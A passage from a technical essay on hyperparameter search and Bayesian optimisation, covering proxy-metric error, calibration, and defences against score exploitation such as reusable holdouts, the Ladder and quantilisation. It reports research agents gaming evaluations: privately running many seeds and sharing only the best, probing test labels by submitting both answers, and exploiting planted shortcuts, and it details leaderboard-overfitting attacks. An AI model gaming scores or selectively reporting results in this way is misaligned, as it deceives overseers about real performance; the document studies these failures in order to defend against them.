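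Their algorithm gradually shortens the length-scales during the search, so that the surrogate allows for more irregular functions. If the shortening is slow enough, the average regret still goes to zero. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) states that GP-UCB keeps a provable bound if its length-scale is no longer than the true one and its assumed norm is no smaller than the true norm. However, length-scales that are too short waste runs. By a lemma of Bull's, halving every length-scale can multiply the function's norm by up to 2^(d/2), which is 128 with 14 hyperparameters. Length-scales that are too long are worse, because they can keep the search from ever finding the optimum.

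### Intervals that are too narrow

Overconfidence can also come from a wrong noise level or from a surrogate, such as a random forest, with no good account of its own ignorance. Suppose the search uses a width of w but the true errors can be as large as c · w · s(x), with c above 1. The argument behind the guarantee then gives

f(x*) − f(x_t) ≤ (c + 1) · w · s(x_t) + (c − 1) · w · s(x*)

The s(x_t) term still shrinks as the search learns. The s(x*) term shrinks only if the search tries a configuration near the best one, and overconfidence can prevent this.

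For example, suppose repeated runs have established that configuration A reaches 90.0%. The surrogate predicts 89.0% for configuration B with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but B's true accuracy is 91.0%. If w stays at 2, B's upper limit is 89.8%, so the search will keep choosing A unless it gets new information about B. With a more realistic standard deviation of 1.2 points, the upper limit would be 91.4% and the search would run B. In the theorem, w grows, so the search would eventually run B even with the smaller standard deviation, once w passed 2.5. Intervals that are too wide do less damage, because the search still converges, although tripling a correct width triples the bound on each run's regret.

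Developers can check calibration by recording the surrogate's 95% interval for the score before each run and counting how many scores fall outside it. The interval has to include the noise in the new score as well as the uncertainty about f. If the surrogate is calibrated and the misses are independent, the probability of 4 or more misses in 20 runs is 1.6%. If the errors are typically three times as large as the surrogate predicts, a simple correction is to multiply all its standard deviations by three. Some of the 20 runs should use random configurations, because a surrogate can be well calibrated near the incumbent and badly overconfident elsewhere.

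The problem is more serious when a language model replaces the surrogate. Brunzema and colleagues cite several studies, including one on molecule search, in which language models' own uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. This is one reason their agent, Sara, consults a Gaussian process.

### Cheap evaluations that mislead

Let b(x) be the bias of a low-compute evaluation of configuration x, meaning its average result minus that of the full evaluation. Averaging over more low-compute runs reduces the surrogate's uncertainty but leaves this bias in its estimate.

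Bogunovic and Krause's theorem also applies to a search that uses only proxy evaluations, because it covers a smooth function whose measurements are off by a fixed, unknown amount of at most ε at each configuration. The average regret on the full evaluation then includes a term of order ε · √γ_T that additional proxy runs cannot remove.

A surrogate's bias can mislead the search only if it varies between configurations. Suppose full training gives 88.0% for a small batch size and 89.5% for a large one, but short runs overrate the small batch by 1.5 points and underrate the large one by 0.5. The short runs then give 89.5% and 89.0%, so the search picks the configuration that is 1.5 points worse. After full training, the chosen configuration can fall short of the best one by at most the range of the bias, here 2 points, plus the gap between its short-run score and the highest short-run score.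 The small proxy models for data mixtures had this problem when the ranking of datasets changed with the learning rate.

A surrogate can combine low-fidelity and full results only if it estimates how closely they agree instead of assuming it. Developers who doubt the low-fidelity evaluations can protect themselves by using half the budget for a separate search with only full evaluations. Halving the number of full runs in this way raises the bound on average regret by a factor of at most √2 (about 1.41), however misleading the low-fidelity results are. The other half can go to low-fidelity runs and to full tests of the configurations they recommend. If the low-fidelity evaluations are good, this protection slows the search somewhat.

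### The limit on any guarantee

All of these results concern the proxy metric f. Suppose that it differs from the target objective G by at most ε at every configuration. Here ε measures the error of specification, not the surrogate's misfit. Let the search return a configuration x̂ whose metric is within r of the best possible, and let x* now be the configuration that is best on the target. Then

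G(x̂) ≥ f(x̂) − ε ≥ f(x*) − r − ε ≥ G(x*) − r − 2ε

The chosen configuration is within r + 2ε of the best target value. Better search, more compute and a better surrogate all reduce r, but not ε. With ε = 2 points, reducing r from 3 points to 0.5 lowers the bound from 7 points to 4.5. Even with a perfect search (r = 0), the bound is 4 points.

Even if the metric is always within 2 points of the target, a search on the metric can lose nearly 4 points on the target. Suppose configuration A has a target value of 80 and a metric of 78, while B has a target value of 76.1 and a metric of 78.1. A perfect search on the metric returns B, which is 3.9 points worse than A on the target.

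Makarova and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the sampling error of cross-validation. Bull applied it to the error of a surrogate, where the configuration with the best prediction is worse than the true best by at most twice the surrogate's largest error.

The actual loss is the shortfall on the metric plus the difference between two errors:

G(x*) − G(x̂) = [f(x*) − f(x̂)] + [e(x̂) − e(x*)], with e(x) = f(x) − G(x)

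Equal errors cancel, but the search selects for high f, so it tends to select for high e(x̂) too, which pushes the loss towards the limit. The bound also depends on the largest error anywhere in the search space, so adding a setting can raise ε but never lower it. When an agent can edit the training program and store the test answers, ε may be almost as large as the whole scale, in which case the guarantee is useless.

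### Why a high correlation is not enough

Developers often defend a metric by citing its correlation with the target over many configurations. Suppose a search space has 1,000 configurations. For 999 of them, the metric equals the target exactly, with values spread evenly between 50 and 90. The last one exploits a flaw in the metric and scores 95, but its target value is 10. The correlation across all 1,000 is 0.97, yet a search that picks the configuration with the highest metric value returns one with a target value of 10. Checking 100 random configurations would miss the exploit nine times out of ten.

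The correlation between the metric and the target also weakens among the top-scoring configurations, even when there is no exploit. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the metric adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the overall correlation is 0.89. Among the 1% of configurations with the highest scores, it is 0.53, because they differ little in quality while the noise is as large as before. A search spends its later runs comparing such configurations.

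### Light and heavy tails

Whether more optimisation helps depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good configurations. Write the score as M = G + E, where the target G is normal with mean zero and variance τ², and the error E is independent of it. If p(m) is the density of scores across configurations, then

E[G | M = m] = τ² · (−d ln p(m) / dm)

By Tweedie's formula, the expected target value at a score of m is proportional to the rate at which the density of scores falls at m, divided by the density at m.

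With normal errors, the relative slope of the density keeps getting steeper, so a higher score always means a better configuration on average, and shrinkage by a constant fraction is right. If the density of large errors falls only exponentially, the relative slope approaches a constant and the expected target value levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with p(m) following a power law proportional to m^(−a), the relative slope is a/m, so the expected target value falls back towards the average as m grows.

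The table shows this for τ = 1. The normal and exponential errors both have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of configurations and 10 for the other 1%.

| Score | Expected target value, normal error | Exponential tails | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
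| 8 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

If the surrogate occasionally makes large errors, a configuration that scores 8 is hardly better than one picked at random, because almost every score that high comes from a large error. A mixture of two normal error distributions only approximates a heavy tail. Unlike under a power law, the expected target value would slowly rise again at far higher scores.

More search usually produces a worse model in this example. About 1 configuration in 360 scores above 6. A random search with 100 runs has a 24% chance of finding one, and a search with 1,000 runs has a 94% chance.

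If the error is independent of the target, the expected target value returns to the average but goes no lower. It can fall below the average when the flaw that inflates the score also damages quality, such as when padding answers raises a model's score but makes it less useful. If the 1% of configurations with large errors had an average target value of −2, the expected target value at a score of 8 would be −1.9. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof about long-tailed discrepancies and the rise and fall of gold-model scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

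A heavy tail in the scores can reflect real differences between configurations. If a few configurations are far better than the rest, the target also has a heavy tail, and a very high score may be genuine. For metrics with a maximum, such as accuracy, the shape of the tail matters less than how many of the configurations that score near the maximum really perform that well.

Maier and colleagues argue that the point where optimisation becomes harmful cannot be located in advance, and that decline under strong optimisation is plausibly the default. The table supports the first claim, since the columns for normal and rare large errors are almost identical up to a score of 4. Whether the second claim holds depends on what the optimiser can reach. A search over a few bounded settings may contain no configuration with a large error, while a search over arbitrary programs probably contains many.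 Developers who tune hyperparameters can also stop and measure the target on their best configurations, which lets them find the turning point after the search has passed it but before anyone deploys the model.

### Conditions to check

| Condition | What it requires | How to check it | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | The kernel can represent the true scores, including jumps | Predict runs left out of the fit, and model crashes separately | A loss remains that more runs do not remove |
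| Kernel settings | Length-scales no longer than the true ones, and a scale that does not shrink to zero | Refit with shorter length-scales, and include some random runs | The search can settle away from the optimum for good |
| Noise | Errors of known size that average out between runs | Repeat some configurations with new seeds and new validation samples | The surrogate learns luck as if it were quality |
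| Calibration | Errors stay within the stated intervals, including near the optimum | Record intervals before each run and count the misses | The search ignores good regions or wastes runs |
| Continued evaluation | Real scores for the configurations that the surrogate recommends | Run the proposed configuration before committing to it | False peaks go uncorrected |
| Cheap evaluations | A bias that varies little between configurations | Run several configurations, including the best ones, at both fidelities | The search finds the best configuration for short runs or small models |
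| Metric and target | A small difference everywhere the search can reach | Measure the target on the highest-scoring configurations | A loss of up to 2ε remains even with perfect search |
| Tails of the error | Very large errors rarer than very good configurations | Measure the target at several levels of the score | More search stops helping or makes the result worse |

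## Detecting and preventing exploitation of the score

A search score can rise because the configurations are improving or because the search is exploiting an error, and a team cannot tell which from the score alone. The team needs measurements that the search does not use, and has to plan most of them before the first run. The table lists the steps in the order a team would take them. As before, μ is the surrogate's prediction, y is the measured score, f is the metric with luck averaged out, and G is the target objective.

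| When | Step | Error it addresses | Does it help if the metric is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Reserve data for the finalists and the report | Measurement (y − f) | No |
| Before | Keep some metrics out of the search | Specification (f − G) | Yes |
| Before | Set limits on secondary metrics | Specification | Yes, for the harms they measure |
| Before | Fix the number of runs | Measurement | Slightly, by giving fewer chances to hit a rare exploit |
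| During | Log every run | Measurement | Only as a record to inspect |
| During | Compare predictions with results | Surrogate (μ − y) | No |
| During | Plot the score against fresh evaluations | Measurement | Only if the fresh evaluation uses another metric |
| During | Confine the search to a trust region | Surrogate | Only if the region cannot move |
| During | Promote candidates to longer or larger runs | Low fidelity | Only if later stages use a better metric |
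| After | Repeat the leading runs and re-score them | Measurement | No |
| After | Choose by a lower confidence bound | Measurement and surrogate | No |
| After | Inspect how the winner earns its score | Specification | Yes |
| After | Sample from the good configurations | Specification | Yes, if exploits are rare |
| Last | Report a result from untouched data | Measurement | No |

A cartwheeling cheetah would pass most of the checks that address only noise or surrogate error, because its high reward is repeatable.

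### Before the first run

The team needs separate data for training, searching, comparing finalists and reporting the final result. Akhbari describes a similar arrangement in AIRA₂, a system of agents for machine-learning research. Its agents train on one part of the data, another part guides selection, and a third stays hidden from the agents and the search until the run ends.

Reserving data does more harm when there is little of it. Lévesque found that a separate selection set made results worse, which suggests that a team with a few hundred examples should use repeated cross-validation for the search and reserve only a report set. Schneider and colleagues mention a compromise used by the program ML-Plan, which explores with cross-validation on part of the training data, then re-evaluates the best configurations on all of it.

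Held-out metrics are most useful when they would fail in a different way from the search score. For the cheetah, one such metric could be the share of time its body is upright. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, tracking the share of properly formatted answers would have exposed the problem. Tracking more metrics also produces more false alarms. If ten independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A metric stops being held out once the team uses it to choose between configurations.

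A constraint rejects any configuration that does too badly on a secondary metric, however high its score. When Chen and colleagues limited needless refusals in one search, the best score fell by more than half, although much of the lost score had probably come from refusing harmless requests. The limit did not address harms that its metric didn't measure.

Noise also weakens constraints. A configuration whose true value misses a limit by one standard error passes 16% of the time. If the search tries 20 such configurations with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass. Finalists therefore need new measurements of the constraint as well as the score.

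The team should also fix the number of runs in advance and count reruns towards it. This does little against ordinary noise in a long search, because going from 100 runs to 1,000 raises the expected best score by only about 0.7 standard errors. Evidence from tuning is mixed on whether the length of a search is linked to the gap between validation and test scores. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas that found no significant link on 17 datasets, but Schröder and colleagues did find one.

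A limit on the number of runs matters more when rare exploits exist, since every run is another chance to find one. But a search can find an exploit on its first run, and a strict limit misses real improvements. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study, only an extremely strict limit on submissions helped.

### While the search runs

The software that launches the runs should write the log, not the agent that proposes them. Akhbari describes agents that privately ran many random seeds and shared only the best result. The best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one, so a method can look improved when nothing has changed. The team also needs the total number of runs, including crashes, abandoned searches and settings tried by hand, to estimate how much of the winning score is due to luck.

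The team should also log the surrogate's prediction before each run. They can then check the direction of the misses as well as counting them to check calibration. If eight newly proposed configurations in a row do worse than predicted, the surrogate is probably too optimistic about the region the search is moving into, since this would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time if each miss were equally likely to go either way. This check takes almost no effort, but it doesn't test the metric itself, because a surrogate can predict a flawed score perfectly.

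The team evaluates each new incumbent on fresh examples that the search does not use and plots the result beside the search score. A constant gap between the curves is only meta-overfitting, but if the fresh result gets worse while the search score improves, the search is overtuning. When two incumbents near 90% accuracy are evaluated on the same 5,000 fresh examples and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 0.3 points, so a drop of less than about 0.6 points is weak evidence of overtuning.

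In the BAITBENCH experiments with planted shortcuts, Prasad and colleagues found that the size of the gap between public and hidden scores separated exploits from honest work better than the presence of a gap did. On the task scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 percentage points in runs classed as reward hacking and 0.5 points in the others, but 69% of those other runs also did at least slightly worse on the hidden test. The comparison is partly circular because the judges could see the hidden scores when they classified the runs.

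The team should use the plot to decide whether to investigate or stop the search. If they also use it to choose the incumbent, the fresh data become another validation set.

A **trust region** limits how far the next configuration can be from the best one so far. The best-known version for Bayesian optimisation is TuRBO, from *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), which searches only inside a box around the current best configuration. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) explains that the box doubles in length after a set number of consecutive improvements. It shrinks after repeated failures, and when it gets too small, the search restarts with a new box.

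The data-mixture example shows how this limits surrogate error. The best of the four runs used 50% web text, 10% code and 40% books and had a loss of 2.942, but the regression recommended 100% books. If each share can move by at most 10 percentage points, the recommendation becomes 50% web text and 50% books, which has an actual loss of 2.859, compared with 3.889 for books alone. The same regression would next recommend 60% books, which has a loss of 2.886. After measuring that higher loss, the search would stay with the equal mixture.

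A search confined to one area can miss a better one elsewhere. TuRBO can search several boxes at once, but they share no information, and *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* notes that researchers have not seen significant improvements from using more than one. TuRBO's reported successes are also in finding good scores quickly, not in avoiding exploits. Its usual settings are loose for that second purpose. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists an initial base side length of 0.8, where each hyperparameter's full range is normally scaled to 1.

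A moving box also does not protect against a flawed metric, because the search can reach an exploit through small steps that each raise the score. Population-based training moves in small steps, and it still found the cartwheel. A box that stays around a trusted configuration would limit this drift, but it would rule out every improvement outside the box.

**Promotion to longer runs.** As in Hyperband, a team can train many configurations briefly and give only the best longer runs. For example, it might train 64 configurations for a sixteenth of the full length, 16 for a quarter and 4 to the end. This takes the compute of 12 full runs instead of 64. Akhbari reports that AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, uses the same idea and drops weak candidates with a test that takes little compute before running one that takes more.

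Promoting only the top configurations to longer runs reveals which ones do well only in short runs, but it also discards ones that start slowly. If the best configuration has a 70% chance of surviving each of two cuts, the team loses it about half the time. The team can estimate this loss by also promoting a few rejected configurations at random. A configuration that exploits a flaw in the metric will pass every stage if they all use that metric.

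### Choosing among the finalists

In the earlier example, the best of 100 equally good configurations scored near 92.4%, although the true accuracy of each was 90%. Now the team re-scores the top ten on 5,000 new examples each, which reduces the standard error from 0.95 points to

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) = 0.0042, or 0.42 percentage points

The expected maximum of ten independent draws is 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's new score should be near 90.65%, a selection bias of 0.65 points instead of 2.4. The team then scores only the winner on a third set. That result has no selection bias and averages 90%, though with 5,000 examples its standard error is still 0.42 points. The team should keep the old and new answers separate, because pooling them would bring back some of the original selection bias.

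Re-scoring also improves the choice when the configurations differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the configuration with the best initial score has an expected true accuracy of 91.7%. Re-scoring the top ten and choosing the one with the best new score raises this to roughly 92.1%. A team that knew every true accuracy could expect 92.4%.

Testing ten finalists on separate sets of 5,000 examples requires 50,000 new examples. If the finalists share one set of 5,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the selection bias falls to about 0.33 points. All ten scores then share an error with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, which affects the reported score but doesn't change which finalist ranks first.

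Testing on new examples does not show whether a good result depended on a lucky training seed. To check that, the team has to retrain the finalists with different seeds, as Jain and Linares did. This is necessary if the team will use the configuration again, for instance in a larger run. If it will deploy the model it has already trained, the seed's effect is fixed in that model, and the team only needs to check whether the result depended on lucky test examples.

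**A lower confidence bound.** Finalists often have unequal amounts of evidence behind them. The team can then choose the configuration with the highest

estimate − κ · standard error

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts against a candidate. Take the earlier example of one configuration (A) that scored 94% on 200 examples and another (B) that scored 93% on 5,000. Their standard errors are 1.7 and 0.36 points. With κ = 2, the lower bounds are 90.6% and 92.3%, so the team picks B. The estimate can also come from the surrogate, although Lévesque's evidence for this concerns the posterior mean and not a lower bound.

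This rule can reject an excellent configuration that has been tested only a few times. It makes no difference when all the standard errors are equal, and it does not help with an exploit that works every time.

**Inspection.** The team then has to find out where the winning method's gain comes from. They can read the code, sample its outputs, reset each change to its default, and check whether the improvement is concentrated in a few kinds of example. Inspection revealed the stored verse numbers in Codex's programs. Inspection takes skilled people's time and is harder when the winning method is long or its outputs are difficult to judge.

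Inspection is most useful for exploits that still work on fresh data, as some did in Wen and colleagues' study. According to Akhbari, the agents found they could choose the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem, or group pieces of code by the language model that had written them.

### The reusable holdout

A team that keeps testing new candidates will eventually run out of fresh data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets a team use the same holdout many times. It compares each model's score on the holdout with its score on a second dataset that the team can use freely, and a budget B limits how often it may reveal a disagreement.

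1. Calculate the model's average score on the open data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, return the average from the open data.
3. Otherwise return the holdout average with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Suppose T is 1 percentage point. If a model scores 90.6% on the open data and 90.2% on the holdout, the search receives the answer 90.6%. If a model scores 92.4% on the open data and 90.1% on the holdout, the search receives an answer close to 90.1%, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much influence on the answers, so the search cannot learn the quirks of individual examples.

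In the original version, the open data are the training set. This would work badly for neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, because nearly every query would produce a large gap. Dwork and colleagues' theorem allows any additional dataset, so a team can use its ordinary validation set instead.

They demonstrated the danger with 10,000 random features and coin-flip labels, using 10,000 examples each for training and holdout. An analyst kept features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used to check the features and to test the classifier. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and in a second test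 with 20 useful features, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average, even when each model depends on earlier answers. The number of models can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of the holdout size. The constants make this impractical for tuning. For 100 models, a budget of 10, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Testing each model on its own fresh set would give the same guarantee with about 166,000 examples in total.

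Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment. But with their threshold of 4 points, an answer can be off by that much, which is more than the difference between most finalists.

A simpler relative, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, and a strict version that stops after the first yes suits tuning better. Suppose the baseline's accuracy is 90% and the holdout has 5,000 examples. The team submits one candidate at a time, checks whether it scores at least 91.3%, and stops using the holdout after the first yes. Every earlier answer was no, so the team has submitted the same candidates it would have without feedback. A candidate no better than the baseline has about a 0.1% chance of passing, so the chance of a false pass among 20 such candidates is about 2%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 92% passes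 97% of the time. The guarantee weakens if the team keeps going after a yes, because later candidates can then depend on information from the holdout.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a related algorithm for competitions, where participants mainly want to know their best result so far. The algorithm uses a loss, so lower is better, and a step size η.

1. Measure the new model's loss on the test data.
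2. If the loss is lower than the best published one by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise publish the old best loss again.

With a step η of 0.5 percentage points and a published best loss of 10.0%, a participant who submits a model with a loss of 9.7% receives a score of 10.0%. A model with a loss of 9.3% receives 9.5%. A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so the participant learns little about the test set.

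In Blum and Hardt's attack on ordinary leaderboards, a participant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61% on the test set but only 50% on new questions. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the number of random submissions that set a new record grows only with about the logarithm of the total, so the participant can identify far fewer submissions to use in the vote.

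The theorem bounds the error of the published best score by a constant times (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test examples. No method's worst-case error can shrink faster than √(log k / n). The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 5,000 examples, 100 submissions and the best choice of η, it allows an error of about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

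Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across the n examples, of the difference in loss between the new model and the best one so far. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through this version, and the rankings barely changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the replay shows that the algorithm does little harm but does not show that it prevents much overfitting.

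They describe this step rule as mainly heuristic, and a participant who knows which examples count can defeat it by changing two answers at a time. If both changes are right, the loss falls by 2/n, which is more than the required √2/n, so the algorithm publishes the new score. On 4,000 yes-or-no questions, 2,000 such submissions would lift random guesses from 50% to about 75%. With a fixed step of 1 point, the participant would need more than 40 net corrections in a single submission to get a new score. This is a realistic concern for research agents, since Akhbari reports that some submitted both possible labels for an example and compared the scores to find the right one.

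Parallel agents also weaken the Ladder if each has its own copy. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Nine agents that share their findings are in effect one participant with nine accounts, so they should share one Ladder.

Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder should supply the main search score. The Ladder returns the same number for every configuration that does not beat the best score so far, so a surrogate cannot learn which of them came close. A team can use full validation scores for the search and keep the holdout that these algorithms protect for occasional checks. Both algorithms only keep the score on a finite test set close to the score on all possible data, so they do not help if the score measures the wrong thing.

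### Sampling instead of taking the maximum

Quantilisation trades a somewhat lower score for a smaller chance of selecting an exploit. A quantiliser starts from a trusted base distribution of options, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the method, proposed by its research fellow Jessica Taylor, in the post *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem it addresses is a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

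In the earlier space of 1,000 configurations, the score equals the target value for every configuration except one exploit, which scores 95 but has a target value of 10.

| Rule | Expected score | Expected target value |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from all configurations | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 90.4 | 81.9 |
| Take the highest score | 95.0 | 10.0 |

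Picking from the top 10% loses 2.7 points compared with the best honest configuration, which scores 90. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% makes the result worse, because the exploit is then one of only ten options.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates and extends Taylor's guarantee. In the terms used here, it is

expected target value ≥ expected score − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

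where k is the average amount by which the score overrates the base distribution, and c is the most by which it underrates any option. The reason for k/q is that a quantiliser chooses each option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. In the example, k is 85/1,000 = 0.085 and c is zero, so with q = 10% the expected loss from overrating is at most 0.85 points, which is exactly the difference in the table. If the score could also underrate some configurations by 1 point, the guarantee would be 9 points weaker, because underrated configurations can hide overrated ones in the average. With no limit on underrating, there is no guarantee at all.

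Carey tested quantilisers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers had better true performance than the maximising agents in all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the demonstrations in two. In the hopping task, only the strictest quantiliser, with q = 1%, clearly beat imitation. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, and quantilisation did not do especially well there, perhaps because the trained networks only approximated a true quantiliser.

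*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from. In hyperparameter tuning, a team could use random configurations from ranges that it considers safe. The full record of a guided search is a poor substitute, because the search picked its later configurations to score highly. Research agents may not provide a trusted distribution either. Most runs in BAITBENCH counted as reward hacking, and if all of these outscored the honest runs, a quantiliser that picked from the top 10% would always choose an exploit.

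Milder optimisation rests on the intuition that exploits take more search to find than good solutions, but these agents often found a shortcut easily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also predicts that this kind of limit would reduce AI agents' performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts everything they plan.

The idea has less of a downside in tuning, because a team can test several configurations before it commits to one. It can pick some finalists at random from the top 10% instead of taking only the highest scores. If the space contained 20 exploits instead of one, all at the top of the ranking, the ten highest-scoring configurations would all be exploits. Ten random picks from the top 100 would include, on average, eight configurations that don't exploit the score, and the team could identify them by measuring the target on all ten.
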